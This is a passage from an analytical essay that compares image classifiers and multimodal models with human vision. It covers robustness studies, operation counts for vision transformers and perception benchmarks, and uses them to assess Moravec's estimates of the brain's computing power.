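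On this account, the weakness comes from adding up very many small contributions, which every network in this comparison does. Nothing suggests that a few more operations would fix it. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks soon defeated most of the defences proposed by 2019. Resisting such attacks does not help with ordinary photographs either. Recht and colleagues tested a network trained to withstand them on their new CIFAR-10 images, and it lost as much accuracy as its score on the original test images predicted. Researchers were still working on explanations when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) appeared.

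Altered pictures may fool people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used models that imitated the first stages of human vision to make pictures that fooled many different networks at once. When people had little time to look, these pictures also influenced what they said they saw. The effect was weaker than on AlexNet, where the search produced a wrong answer for every picture, and it depended on the short viewing time. But it means that some of what misleads the networks also misleads the quick first pass of human vision, which is the part that classifiers most resemble.

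The comparison is also uneven in a way no time limit can fix, because Szegedy's search uses the network's weights, and nobody can read the weights of a brain. Elsayed's group had to make pictures that fooled networks and hope that they would also fool people. Among the digit networks, the effect had carried over only in part. People may have blind spots as small as AlexNet's that no one knows how to find.

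## Later image models and what they cost to run

By 2021, several image models did as well as people on most of the distorted pictures that AlexNet, VGG and ResNet had failed to recognize. If robust recognition is a better milestone than the ImageNet contest, Moravec's estimates should be compared with these models' operation counts. Some of these models do no more arithmetic per picture than ResNet-50.

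### The gap narrows

The Tübingen laboratory that had tested ResNet-152 against people in 2018 repeated the comparison with more pictures, people and networks. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures for *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Twelve sets reused the earlier distortions, such as blur, noise and rotation. The other five contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs repainted in another style, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 everyday categories.

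The 52 networks included three new kinds. CLIP, from OpenAI, was trained to match pictures with their captions. ViT-L is a vision transformer, a design that cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other. Noisy Student is a convolutional network trained partly on labels supplied by another network.

| Network | Training pictures | Average accuracy, 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
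|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| VGG-16 | 1.3 million | 53.0% | 0.198 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.3 million | 58.4% | 0.190 |
| ResNet-50, more pictures | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

ViT-L scored above the human average, Noisy Student scored far above it, and CLIP came close to it. But people were still more robust on five of the sets: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and shape-texture mixtures. As in 2018, the time limit may have lowered the human scores.

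The last column shows whether a network and a person fail on the same pictures. If o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, the error consistency is

(o − e) / (1 − e)

Agreement has to be corrected for chance because two people who each get 95% of the pictures right must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they have no mistakes in common. They would agree on 90.5% by chance. Noisy Student, the most accurate network, scores about the same as AlexNet on the corrected measure, so it is more accurate than people but doesn't make mistakes like theirs.

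### More pictures, same arithmetic

The ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures is the most informative network in the table for the comparison with Moravec. It does the same 7.7 billion FLOPs per picture as the ordinary ResNet-50 but scores 11.8 points higher, which closes two-thirds of the gap to ViT-L. Different weights therefore supplied most of the robustness that ResNet-50 lacked, with no extra inference compute.

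A regression over all 52 networks supports this. Training on more pictures than ImageNet contains had a strong effect on accuracy (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹). Whether a network was a transformer or a convolutional network had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.86), but it interacted with the amount of data.

Training data also affects which mistakes a network makes. On sketches, the error consistency between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on the same photographs, was 0.74. It was 0.44 between two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on photographs and the other on repainted photographs.

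CLIP's robustness is harder to explain, because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, training method and design. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on less familiar photographs. To test whether better labels were the reason, Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on it, but the model was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50.

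Captions don't seem to be the reason either. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), models that learned from ImageNet pictures with captions were no more robust than classifiers trained on the same pictures without them. The pictures themselves are therefore the most likely cause. But *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes other work in which captions did help, when there were enough pictures and the text was descriptive enough.

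None of this solved the problem of deliberately altered pictures. Geirhos's group tested five versions of ResNet-50, four of them trained to resist such changes. The stronger that training, the less accurate the network was on randomly distorted pictures, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. The same training did make the networks rely more on shape, as people do.

### Counting a vision transformer's operations

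A vision transformer turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, called a token. As Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, a picture 224 pixels wide, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Each layer multiplies every token by the same weights, so the program uses each weight once per token:

multiply-adds ≈ number of weights × number of patches

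This leaves out attention, in which the program compares every token with every other and mixes them accordingly. For T tokens of D numbers each, attention adds about 2 × T² × D multiply-adds per layer. Its share of the computation grows with the size of the picture, because doubling the number of patches quadruples the number of pairs.

ViT-22B, which a Google team built in 2023, was the largest vision transformer of its time. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, give it 48 layers and tokens 6,144 numbers long. The count for one layer and then for the network goes as follows:

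- The attention step has four grids of 6,144 × 6,144 weights, or 151 million.
- The other step has two grids of 6,144 × 24,576 weights, or 302 million.
- Over 48 layers, the 453 million weights per layer make 21.7 billion.
- Applied to 256 patches, they take 5.57 trillion multiply-adds.

Attention takes only another 0.04 trillion multiply-adds, so one 224-pixel image needs about 5.6 trillion in total (11.2 trillion FLOPs), roughly 500 times as many as ResNet-152 needs for one crop.

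The same rule can show which unit a paper uses. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a family of networks with convolutions in the early layers and attention in the later ones, and compares them with DeiT-B, a transformer with 86 million weights. It lists DeiT-B at 55.4 billion FLOPs for a picture 384 pixels wide. The picture has 576 patches, each 16 pixels wide, so the rule gives 49.5 billion multiply-adds, and attention brings the total to 55.6 billion. The figures listed as FLOPs must therefore be multiply-adds.

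CoAtNet-7, the largest network in its family, takes 2.6 trillion multiply-adds, or 5.2 trillion FLOPs, for a picture 512 pixels wide. Gunnar Zarncke's *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* treats the 2.6 trillion as FLOPs, so its estimate for the whole brain should double, from 8 × 10¹⁵ to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Dai and colleagues also list 5.2 trillion for the transformer ViT-G/14 on pictures 518 pixels wide. The rule gives about 2.8 trillion multiply-adds, so that entry is probably in FLOPs. CoAtNet-7 and ViT-G/14 need about the same amount of arithmetic, although the published comparison makes CoAtNet-7 appear to need half as much.

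### What the extra arithmetic bought

The next table compares ViT-22B with smaller transformers. For each model, the researchers kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a final layer to sort images into ImageNet's categories. The multiply-adds include attention and are calculated with the rule above. The accuracies are top-1.

| Network | Weights | Multiply-adds, 224 pixels | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
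|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.09 billion | 0.018 trillion | 84.2% | 75.1% | 56.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.3 billion | 0.06 trillion | 86.7% | 78.6% | 63.8% |
| ViT-G/14 | 1.8 billion | 0.48 trillion | 89.0% | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| ViT-e/14 | 3.9 billion | 1.0 trillion | 89.3% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 5.6 trillion | 89.5% | 83.2% | 74.3% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both networks were trained on the same collection of about four billion pictures. ViT-22B used five and a half times the arithmetic and scored only 0.2 points higher on ImageNet, but nearly 3 points higher on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects at odd angles. Accuracy on harder pictures was still rising with network size after ImageNet accuracy had almost levelled off.

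ViT-22B also lost less accuracy than ResNet-152 on new photographs, dropping 6.4 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with 11.3 for ResNet-152. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier networks predicts an accuracy of about 79% on ImageNetV2, 4 points below what ViT-22B achieved.

Djolonga and his co-authors raised ViT-22B's ObjectNet score to 87.6% by training a text model to match category names to the network's output, as CLIP does. People scored about 95% in the pilot study, so the gap between people and models fell from more than 40 points for AlexNet's generation to about 7. The same version of ViT-22B scored 90.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

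Djolonga and colleagues also tested ViT-22B on the Tübingen pictures that pair one object's shape with another's texture. The version that takes pictures 384 pixels wide chose the shape 87% of the time, the highest figure recorded for a vision model at that time. People choose it 96% of the time. A 384-pixel picture has 27 × 27 = 729 whole patches, so this version needs about 16 trillion multiply-adds, nearly three times as many as the 224-pixel version.

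A model can learn to prefer shape with far fewer than the 16 trillion multiply-adds ViT-22B uses. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos's group trained on repainted pictures in 2018 chose the shape 81% of the time with 3.9 billion. ViT-22B did about 4,000 times as much arithmetic and chose the shape 6 percentage points more often. It is a much better classifier in other respects, but on this measure most of the improvement had already come from the choice of training pictures.

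Size does set a limit, however. Zhai and colleagues trained transformers with between five million and two billion weights on up to three billion pictures, and their smallest model did no better when it had more pictures to learn from. The largest kept improving even between one and three billion. They found that error falls with the computing spent on training roughly as

E = a(C + d)⁻ᵇ + c

where C is the training compute, E is the error and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The constant c is the error that would remain however much computing went into training, and they took it as a sign of a ceiling on ImageNet itself.

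At ten pictures a second, the most demanding of these models requires about 4,000 times as many FLOP/s as the least demanding. The last column shows each figure divided by 10¹³, which is Moravec's 1998 rate applied to ten billion visual neurons.

| Model and picture width | Multiply-adds per picture | FLOP/s | Ratio to 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures, 224 | 3.9 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1/130 |
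| CLIP, smaller version, 224 | 4.3 billion | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1/120 |
| ViT-L, 224 | 61 billion | 1.2 × 10¹² | 1/8 |
| CoAtNet-7, 512 | 2.6 trillion | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 5 |
| ViT-22B, 224 | 5.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 11 |
| ViT-22B, 384 | 16 trillion | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 32 |

The CLIP row is for the version Geirhos's group tested. It cuts the picture into only 49 patches, and its image encoder has about 86 million weights. This version came close to the human average on the 17 altered sets with barely more arithmetic than ResNet-50. ViT-L, which beat that average, would need about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is close to the visual system's share of Moravec's 1988 figure and an eighth of its share of his 1998 figure. ViT-22B at 224 pixels needs about as much as he assigned to the entire brain.

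While these models grew, other researchers reached ordinary ImageNet accuracy with much less computation. CoAtNet-0 gets 81.6% top-1 with 4.2 billion multiply-adds, whereas ResNet-152 gets 78.3% with 11.3 billion. EfficientNet-B2, the network behind Joseph Carlsmith's brain estimate, roughly matches Andrej Karpathy's score with one billion FLOPs per picture, or two billion if the published count is in multiply-adds. The ResNet-101 set-up that beat his score in 2015 needs 540 billion. In distillation, a small network learns from a large one's answers. A ViT-B distilled from ViT-22B reached 88.6% on ImageNet with about 56 billion multiply-adds, a hundredth of what ViT-22B needs for a 224-pixel picture. That score doesn't measure whether the small network inherited the large one's robustness.

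### Multimodal models and basic perception

Since about 2023 the best-known image models have been multimodal language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, which answer questions about pictures. Because they do far more than name objects, researchers test them on other parts of vision, where they do much worse than people.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) assembled 388 questions for *BabyVision* that need little language or knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle, finding the odd shape out or counting the blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered every question. The researchers set each model to its highest reasoning level and averaged three runs.

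| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 13.7% |
| Judging space and depth | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 12.8% |
| Recognising patterns | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 17.0% |
| All questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

Adults counted the blocks in a stack without a mistake, while the best model got 20.5% right. Chen's group also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently outscored the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The children's scores are only a rough guide because they come from so few questions and a single school, but the gap between the models and the adults is too large for such doubts to matter.

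The researchers think the models fail because they translate the picture into words before reasoning about it, and words lose the exact course of a line or the shape of an edge. They also had image generators draw the answers to a subset of the questions. The best generator scored 18.3%, and none solved a maze. So a lack of words for what is in the picture can't be the whole explanation, although the generators may simply be weaker than the language models.

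*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) found a similar gap when people and models had to pick out the spatially inconsistent item among those labelled in a scene. People got 79% to 87% right, depending on the number of labels, and GPT-5, the best model, got 31% to 38%. Guessing would give 4% to 12%.

Multimodal language models do less well than one might expect even at naming things. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested them on 31,250 ImageNet pictures, and the best open model scored 64.3% against the original labels and 72.6% against corrected ones. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the full validation set with the original labels. The closed models may well be better, and a model that answers in words can be marked wrong for giving a name outside ImageNet's list.

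Some later models also still relied on texture. GPT-4V was among the models that relied least on shape in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), and using a larger language model did not reliably increase reliance on shape. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) reports that enlarging the language model without improving the part that processes the image leaves systematic weaknesses on unfamiliar images.

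These scores go out of date quickly. *BabyVision* tested models from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (July 2026), GPT-5 scored 42% on the hardest of three groups of tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 56%. Over a similar period, Google's models went from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Greater accuracy need not make a model more like a person, though, which is the argument in the title of *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026). That study tested whether models, including some as recent as GPT-5.5, group separate marks into shapes as people do.

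The next table sets the best model score from these comparisons beside the human one.

| Test | People | Best model tested | Year of the model's score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with corrected labels, one guess | 97.4% (best of five) | 98.6% | 2022 | yes, though not on objects alone |
| 17 altered sets, average | below 73.3% | 82.9% | 2021 | yes, though not on five of the sets |
| ObjectNet | about 95% | 87.6% | 2023 | no |
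| Choosing shape over texture | 96% | 87% | 2023 | no |
| Spotting spatial inconsistencies | 79% to 87% | 31% to 38% | 2026 | no |
| *BabyVision* | 94.1% | 49.7% | 2026 | no |

The computing behind the multimodal scores is harder to state because Chen and colleagues do not report operation counts. Calculating them would require knowing how many weights Gemini or GPT uses for each token and how many tokens are in each answer. Open models allow a rough estimate because their names usually include their size. Qwen3VL-32B has about 32 billion weights, so every 1,000 tokens it reads or writes take about 32 trillion multiply-adds, nearly six times what ViT-22B needs for a 224-pixel picture. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, human vision would take more than six seconds to do this, even at the 1998 rate of 10¹³ operations per second.

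Qwen3VL-32B got 17.4% on *BabyVision*. The version with 4 billion weights, which does an eighth of the arithmetic per token, got 14.6%, and the one with 8 billion got 13.1%. Much of a language model's arithmetic goes into language, so the total overstates the amount used for vision. Still, an eightfold increase in computing barely improved basic perception in this family of models.

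## What should count as human-level vision

By 2022 the best models made fewer mistakes on ImageNet than the most accurate trained person, yet the leading models of 2025 usually miscounted the blocks in a picture of a stack. A date for human-level vision therefore depends on what the phrase covers. The usual date is 2015, and the argument for checking Moravec's estimate against that year's classifiers has three premises:

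- A computing estimate for vision gets its test when a machine matches people at vision.
- Classifying ImageNet photographs is a fair sample of vision.
- Machines matched people at it in 2015.

If all three hold, the operation counts of the 2015 classifiers put a ceiling on the computing that human vision needs.

The premise about 2015 is weak because the early claims that year relied on a statistical tie with one person. But models had surpassed even trained people by 2022, so someone defending the argument could move the date a few years later and keep the rest.

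Moravec's estimate can be tested before machines match human vision, because his scale also covers animals. He rated a 100-MIPS robot that could follow roads as the equal of a housefly, and put a guppy at about 1,000 MIPS. A machine that did everything a guppy does with a tenth of that computing power would show that his estimate was too high.

The comparison depends mostly on ImageNet being a fair sample of what people do with their eyes, and it clearly isn't a random one. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, list other uses of vision, such as tracking objects, separating them from their background, avoiding obstacles and grasping things. Some of these depend on the dorsal stream, a chain of cortical areas that helps steer the eyes and shape the hand for grasping. Recognition depends mainly on another chain, the ventral stream, which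 runs along the underside of the brain to the inferior temporal cortex. Moravec's estimate for the visual system has to cover both streams.

A narrow task can still be informative if we know what share of the brain's power it uses. Moravec treated chess this way when he assumed that Kasparov's brain worked inefficiently on a problem so foreign to it. Telling 120 dog breeds apart seems similar to chess, since people learn it late and with effort. Recognising a cup is closer to the "more common skills" that Moravec expected machines to match after chess. ImageNet mixes both kinds of task, and the models' lead over people in 2022 came from the animals, not the objects. Beating people at dog breeds may mostly mean that people use their visual systems inefficiently for that task.

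### A score on a fixed test

There is a decent argument for accepting the score anyway. The test was public, the rules were the same for everyone, and nobody could change them after a machine had passed. Without a fixed test, a sceptic can always find something else that machines do badly.

DiCarlo and colleagues describe a similar standard for science. By one definition, researchers understand object recognition once they can build a system that performs as well as human vision, whatever it looks like inside. John McCarthy would probably have agreed. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* he rejected what he took to be an argument that neural nets are a good approach because animals have them. He replied that evolution can't reach every design that an engineer can. A classifier that passes the test by a method no animal uses still passes, and its operation count is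 an upper bound on the computation the test requires.

But the standard works only if people agree on the right images, tasks and measures, and DiCarlo and colleagues warn that this choice "cannot be taken lightly". They point out that if an object always made the same pattern on the retina, recognising it would take little more than looking up stored patterns, and machines were already far better than people at such tasks in 2012. A machine can therefore truly outperform people on a test without solving the hard part of vision, which is recognising objects when those patterns vary. ImageNet is much harder than this imaginary case, though its photographers usually framed their subjects well, which removes some of the difficulty.

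The rule against moving the goal also applies to people who claim success. Moravec couldn't have picked ImageNet in 1998, since the contest began in 2010. Writers such as Joseph Carlsmith and Gunnar Zarncke had good reasons to compare classifiers with the brain, but they chose classification as the goal after seeing that machines could do it well.

### Recognising an object at a glance

Neuroscientists have a narrower target, core object recognition, which doesn't require telling dog breeds apart. It means identifying an object after seeing it for less than 200 milliseconds near the centre of gaze, without any hint of what to expect, and despite changes in the object's position, size, pose and background.

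According to DiCarlo and colleagues, people can respond to a picture in about 350 milliseconds and monkeys in about 250, including the time it takes to move. Thorpe and colleagues found in 1996 that electrical recordings from the human scalp reflect an object's identity within 150 milliseconds. People can also recognise pictures shown one after another for less than 100 milliseconds each, which supports Moravec's assumed rate of ten images a second. In ordinary life, however, the eye rests on each spot for 200 to 500 milliseconds. A classifier that processed one picture for each of these spots would handle two to five a second and need only a fifth to a half of the computing that ten a second requires.

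Recognizing objects is difficult because one object can produce an endless variety of patterns on the retina. DiCarlo and colleagues explain this with geometry. If 1,000 neurons respond to a picture, their firing rates define a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. As a car turns or moves closer, the point moves, and all the possible views of the car form a surface. In the retina's signals, the surface for cars is tangled up with the surfaces for other things, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each stage of the ventral stream flattens and separates the surfaces a little. By the end, comparing a weighted sum of the firing rates with a threshold is enough to tell cars from everything else.

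A classifier's last layer is also a set of weighted sums, so the network has to do the same untangling in the layers before it. Both systems also seem to do most of their processing in one pass. *Beyond core object recognition* cites several lines of evidence that a single forward sweep through the visual areas largely solves tasks of this kind. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared the resulting representations and found that the networks' rivaled those in IT cortex. This is the best scientific case for an early milestone, because it compares the two systems on the same task and leaves out the parts of vision that classifiers never attempted.

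A later experiment from the same line of research is less favourable. For *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) made 2,400 pictures, each showing a computer model of one of 24 everyday objects at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated background. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. The researchers collected about 930,000 choices from 1,472 people, and tested five macaques and several networks on the same pictures.

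They wanted to know whether the networks found the same things difficult as people did. Their measure was

consistency = r(network, people) / √(r(network, network) × r(people, people))

Here r(network, people) is the correlation between the two patterns of difficulty. Each term under the root is the correlation between two halves of one side's data, so dividing by the root corrects for noise. A perfect copy of the average person would score 1. The table compares a separate group of five people, the five monkeys and Inception-v3, the most human-like of the networks.

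| What the pattern covers | Other people | Monkeys | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pairs of objects are easy to confuse | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.8 |
| Which pictures are hard | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Which pictures are hard, for each wrong option | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the network matches people as closely as monkeys do. All the systems tend to confuse camels with dogs, for example. On single pictures, in the second row, the network matches people less closely than monkeys do. Squaring the consistency gives the share of the explainable variation in people's results that another system predicts, which in this row is 38% for the network, 59% for monkeys and 92% for other people.

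Rajalingham's group tried to make the network more consistent with people by making its input more like the retina's, giving its final stage more examples, and retraining all its weights on the same kind of artificial pictures. None of these changes helped significantly, and training it only on the artificial pictures made it less consistent. Among networks trained on ImageNet, though, the more accurate designs agreed with people more closely, with a correlation of 0.97. That trend didn't hold for later models on another measure, where Noisy Student matched people's mistakes no better than AlexNet did.

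Human-level vision may not require making the same mistakes as humans. A chess program can beat everyone without blundering where people do. An upper bound on the computing needed for human-level vision requires only equal performance, so a network that reaches the right answers by another route still provides one. But the mismatch in mistakes is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the network as a model of the cortex and estimate the cortex's computing from the network's layers.

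Language also complicates the standard. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on a large set of experiments, reports that monkeys' sorting of pictures into categories most resembled that of networks trained only on images, while people's sorting was closer to that of networks that had also learned to match images with language. Monkeys could learn to separate indoor from outdoor scenes or large objects from small ones and apply the rule to new pictures, but they couldn't do this for Eastern and Western cultural objects. ImageNet's labels are English nouns, so the contest partly measures knowledge of words and customs, and a monkey with excellent eyesight would fail it for lack of that knowledge.

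### Recognition that survives new conditions

Fog, odd angles and strange backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the networks of 2012 to 2015 much more than they reduce people's. If human-level vision includes coping with such changes, these networks had not reached it by 2015. Wardle and Baker (2020), in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, include this ability in the definition of object recognition. The light that reaches the eye from an object changes with viewing angle, lighting and distance, so a system that can't generalise across those changes hasn't really recognised the object.

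One reply is that people also fail outside familiar conditions, and Rajalingham and colleagues' results give this some support. People, monkeys and Inception-v3 all did better when the object was large, near the centre and close to its usual pose, and the three patterns were very similar. Nobody had trained the network to show this pattern, and Rajalingham and colleagues suspect that it learned it from the way people frame photographs.

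This reply rules out a standard of perfection, but people and machines still fail at different rates. The fair test is whether a machine fails more often than people on the same pictures, shown for the same time. Several models passed that test in 2021 on average across the Tübingen laboratory's altered pictures, but the best model of 2023 still failed more often than people on ObjectNet's household objects.

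How researchers choose their pictures matters as much here as it did for ImageNet. Kar et al. (2019) ran a two-choice test with 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, and sorted the pictures by comparing monkeys with AlexNet. They found 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys did much better, and 149 "control" images, on which the two did about equally well. The other 905 belonged to neither group. This was a sensible way to find out what the brain does that AlexNet doesn't, but a test made only of the 266 challenge images would exaggerate the human advantage, because they were chosen for AlexNet's poor performance. A critic could use the same method to collect pictures that people get wrong and networks get right, such as pictures of terriers.

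Rajalingham's pictures are safer evidence because the researchers drew the angles, sizes and backgrounds at random instead of searching for failures. But there is no natural limit to the changes in viewing conditions a test could include, so someone has to decide in advance which ones count.

### Seeing well enough to get about

Moravec's estimate came out of work on robots that had to find their way around, rather than on image classification. He recalled that simple stereo vision, which judges depth by comparing two views, convinced him in the early 1970s that computers were much too slow.

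*Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)* describes how a PDP-10 steered Moravec's first vehicle, the Stanford Cart. The computer turned pictures from a sliding camera into a sparse three-dimensional map of about 100 distinctive features, then used the map to work out where the Cart had moved and to avoid obstacles. It needed about ten minutes for each metre and lost track of the Cart's position about every 20 metres. At 1 MIPS, ten minutes is 600 million instructions, less than half of what AlexNet does to classify one photograph.

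More than 20 years later, Moravec was still working on the same problem. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he says that he had spent more than 30 years on practical three-dimensional perception, so that robots could navigate very reliably and also recognise objects. His newer program used camera views to build a map of a room, detailed to the centimetre. With 1,000 MIPS, it could guide a robot at up to two feet a second, a slow walk. He planned to add routines that would search the finished map for walls and doors, and then for smaller things such as furniture and people, so naming objects depended on first knowing where things were.

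Moravec's animal comparisons also support judging vision by how well it guides movement. By 2003 he was estimating about 50,000 MIPS for each gram of nerve tissue, and he thought that the power of a guppy's brain, about 1,000 MIPS, would be enough to guide a working robot through unfamiliar places. Robots that could do almost any simple chore would need the 10,000 MIPS of a lizard. The guppy is a benchmark because it can swim around without hitting things, not because it can name what it sees. *The Universal Robot* explains that Moravec valued this ability so highly because human ancestors had survived for hundreds of millions of years by "seeing and moving in the physical world", and large parts of the brain had become efficient at it.

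The best argument for defining human-level vision broadly is that Moravec's estimate covered all of human vision. Object recognition was among his aims, so ImageNet is relevant, but it tests only one part of vision.

There is no agreed test for seeing in general, but Moravec had a practical one for robots. In his experience, customers sent back a robot that worked for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot. After six months of successful work, they would tolerate one such failure, as they would an employee's sick day.

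By comparison, ResNet's contest entry missed 3.57% of photographs when allowed five guesses for each. At ten pictures a second, that would be roughly one mistake every three seconds. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a robot sees many similar frames in a row and can average over them. But by the same calculation, Karpathy's 5.1% would mean one mistake every two seconds, and people don't misread their surroundings that often, because they move, look again and use what they already know about the room. A test on separate photographs doesn't measure how much this helps people or machines.

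### Whether brittle networks lacked computing power

Most of the evidence suggests that, for ordinary recognition, the networks of 2015 needed better training more than extra arithmetic. The clearest case is the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures. This result doesn't conflict with Moravec's estimate, because his figure didn't include training.

In Rajalingham's experiment, the researchers compared the errors that remained once they had removed everything the networks shared with people. Two copies of Inception-v3 with different random starting weights shared 79% of the explainable variation in these errors. Networks with different designs shared 70%, but copies of Inception-v3 with a changed set of training pictures shared only 57%. The training pictures therefore affected these errors more than the network's design did. However, changing the pictures didn't make the networks' errors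 more like people's.

Other evidence suggests that some processing was missing. Kar et al. recorded from 424 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys while the animals looked at pictures. For each ten-millisecond step, they trained a simple decoder to identify the object from this activity, and noted when the decoder became as accurate as the monkeys. This took a median of 115 milliseconds for the control images and 145 for the challenge images, which AlexNet got wrong.

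The neurons began responding to both groups of pictures at practically the same time, so a slow start doesn't explain the extra 30 milliseconds. People were also about 25 milliseconds slower to answer on the challenge images. Kar et al. think the delay reflects recurrent processing, in which signals loop back within an area or return from later areas to earlier ones. The cortex has many such connections, while AlexNet has none. Networks without loops predicted about half of the variation in the neurons' first responses to a picture, but less than a fifth of the variation in their responses between 150 and 200 milliseconds.

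Very deep networks predicted the late responses better, and so did shallower networks with loops. This makes sense, because running a loop three times is like running three layers in a row that share their weights. The loop saves memory but not arithmetic, since the program repeats the multiply-adds on every pass. Either way, the harder pictures seem to need more steps than AlexNet takes.

Any estimate of how much more computing that implies is rough. If the cortex worked at a constant rate from the moment the picture appeared, taking 145 milliseconds instead of 115 would mean about a quarter more computing. But signals take 70 to 100 milliseconds to reach the inferior temporal cortex. Counting only the time after that, the harder pictures get between 1.7 and 3 times as much processing there. Time doesn't measure operations, so a program could need many more steps to imitate what a loop of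 neurons does. Still, these multiples are far below the factor of 1,000 in Carlsmith's highest case, and below the 16-fold difference in arithmetic between AlexNet and ResNet-152.

Depth also turned out to be partly replaceable. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) combined several neural and behavioural tests into one score for how closely a network resembles the primate system for core object recognition. Researchers later used the score to guide the design of a shallow network with recurrent connections and only four areas, each matched to one in the monkey's ventral stream. It did well both at naming objects and on the brain measures.

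*Beyond core object recognition* warns that these results may not extend to objects that are partly hidden or crowded by others, where recognition probably needs more than the forward sweep. Those conditions are ordinary in a kitchen, and an estimate of the computing needed for quick glances at one clear object may be too low for them.

For depth, motion and moving about, the record of robots is the only guide, and it is a problem for Moravec. In 2003 he thought that robots with a lizard's 10,000 MIPS might be doing almost any simple chore by about 2020. By his estimate, there was enough computing power by 2016, when researchers timed the small TX1 module running VGG at about 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, some 15 times the lizard's figure on the one-for-one rule. Yet no such robot was on sale in 2020. Either a lizard's abilities take much more computing than he thought, or the hardware was ready and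 nobody knew how to program it. McCarthy had argued for the second explanation in 1976, when machines were about a million times slower than Moravec wanted.
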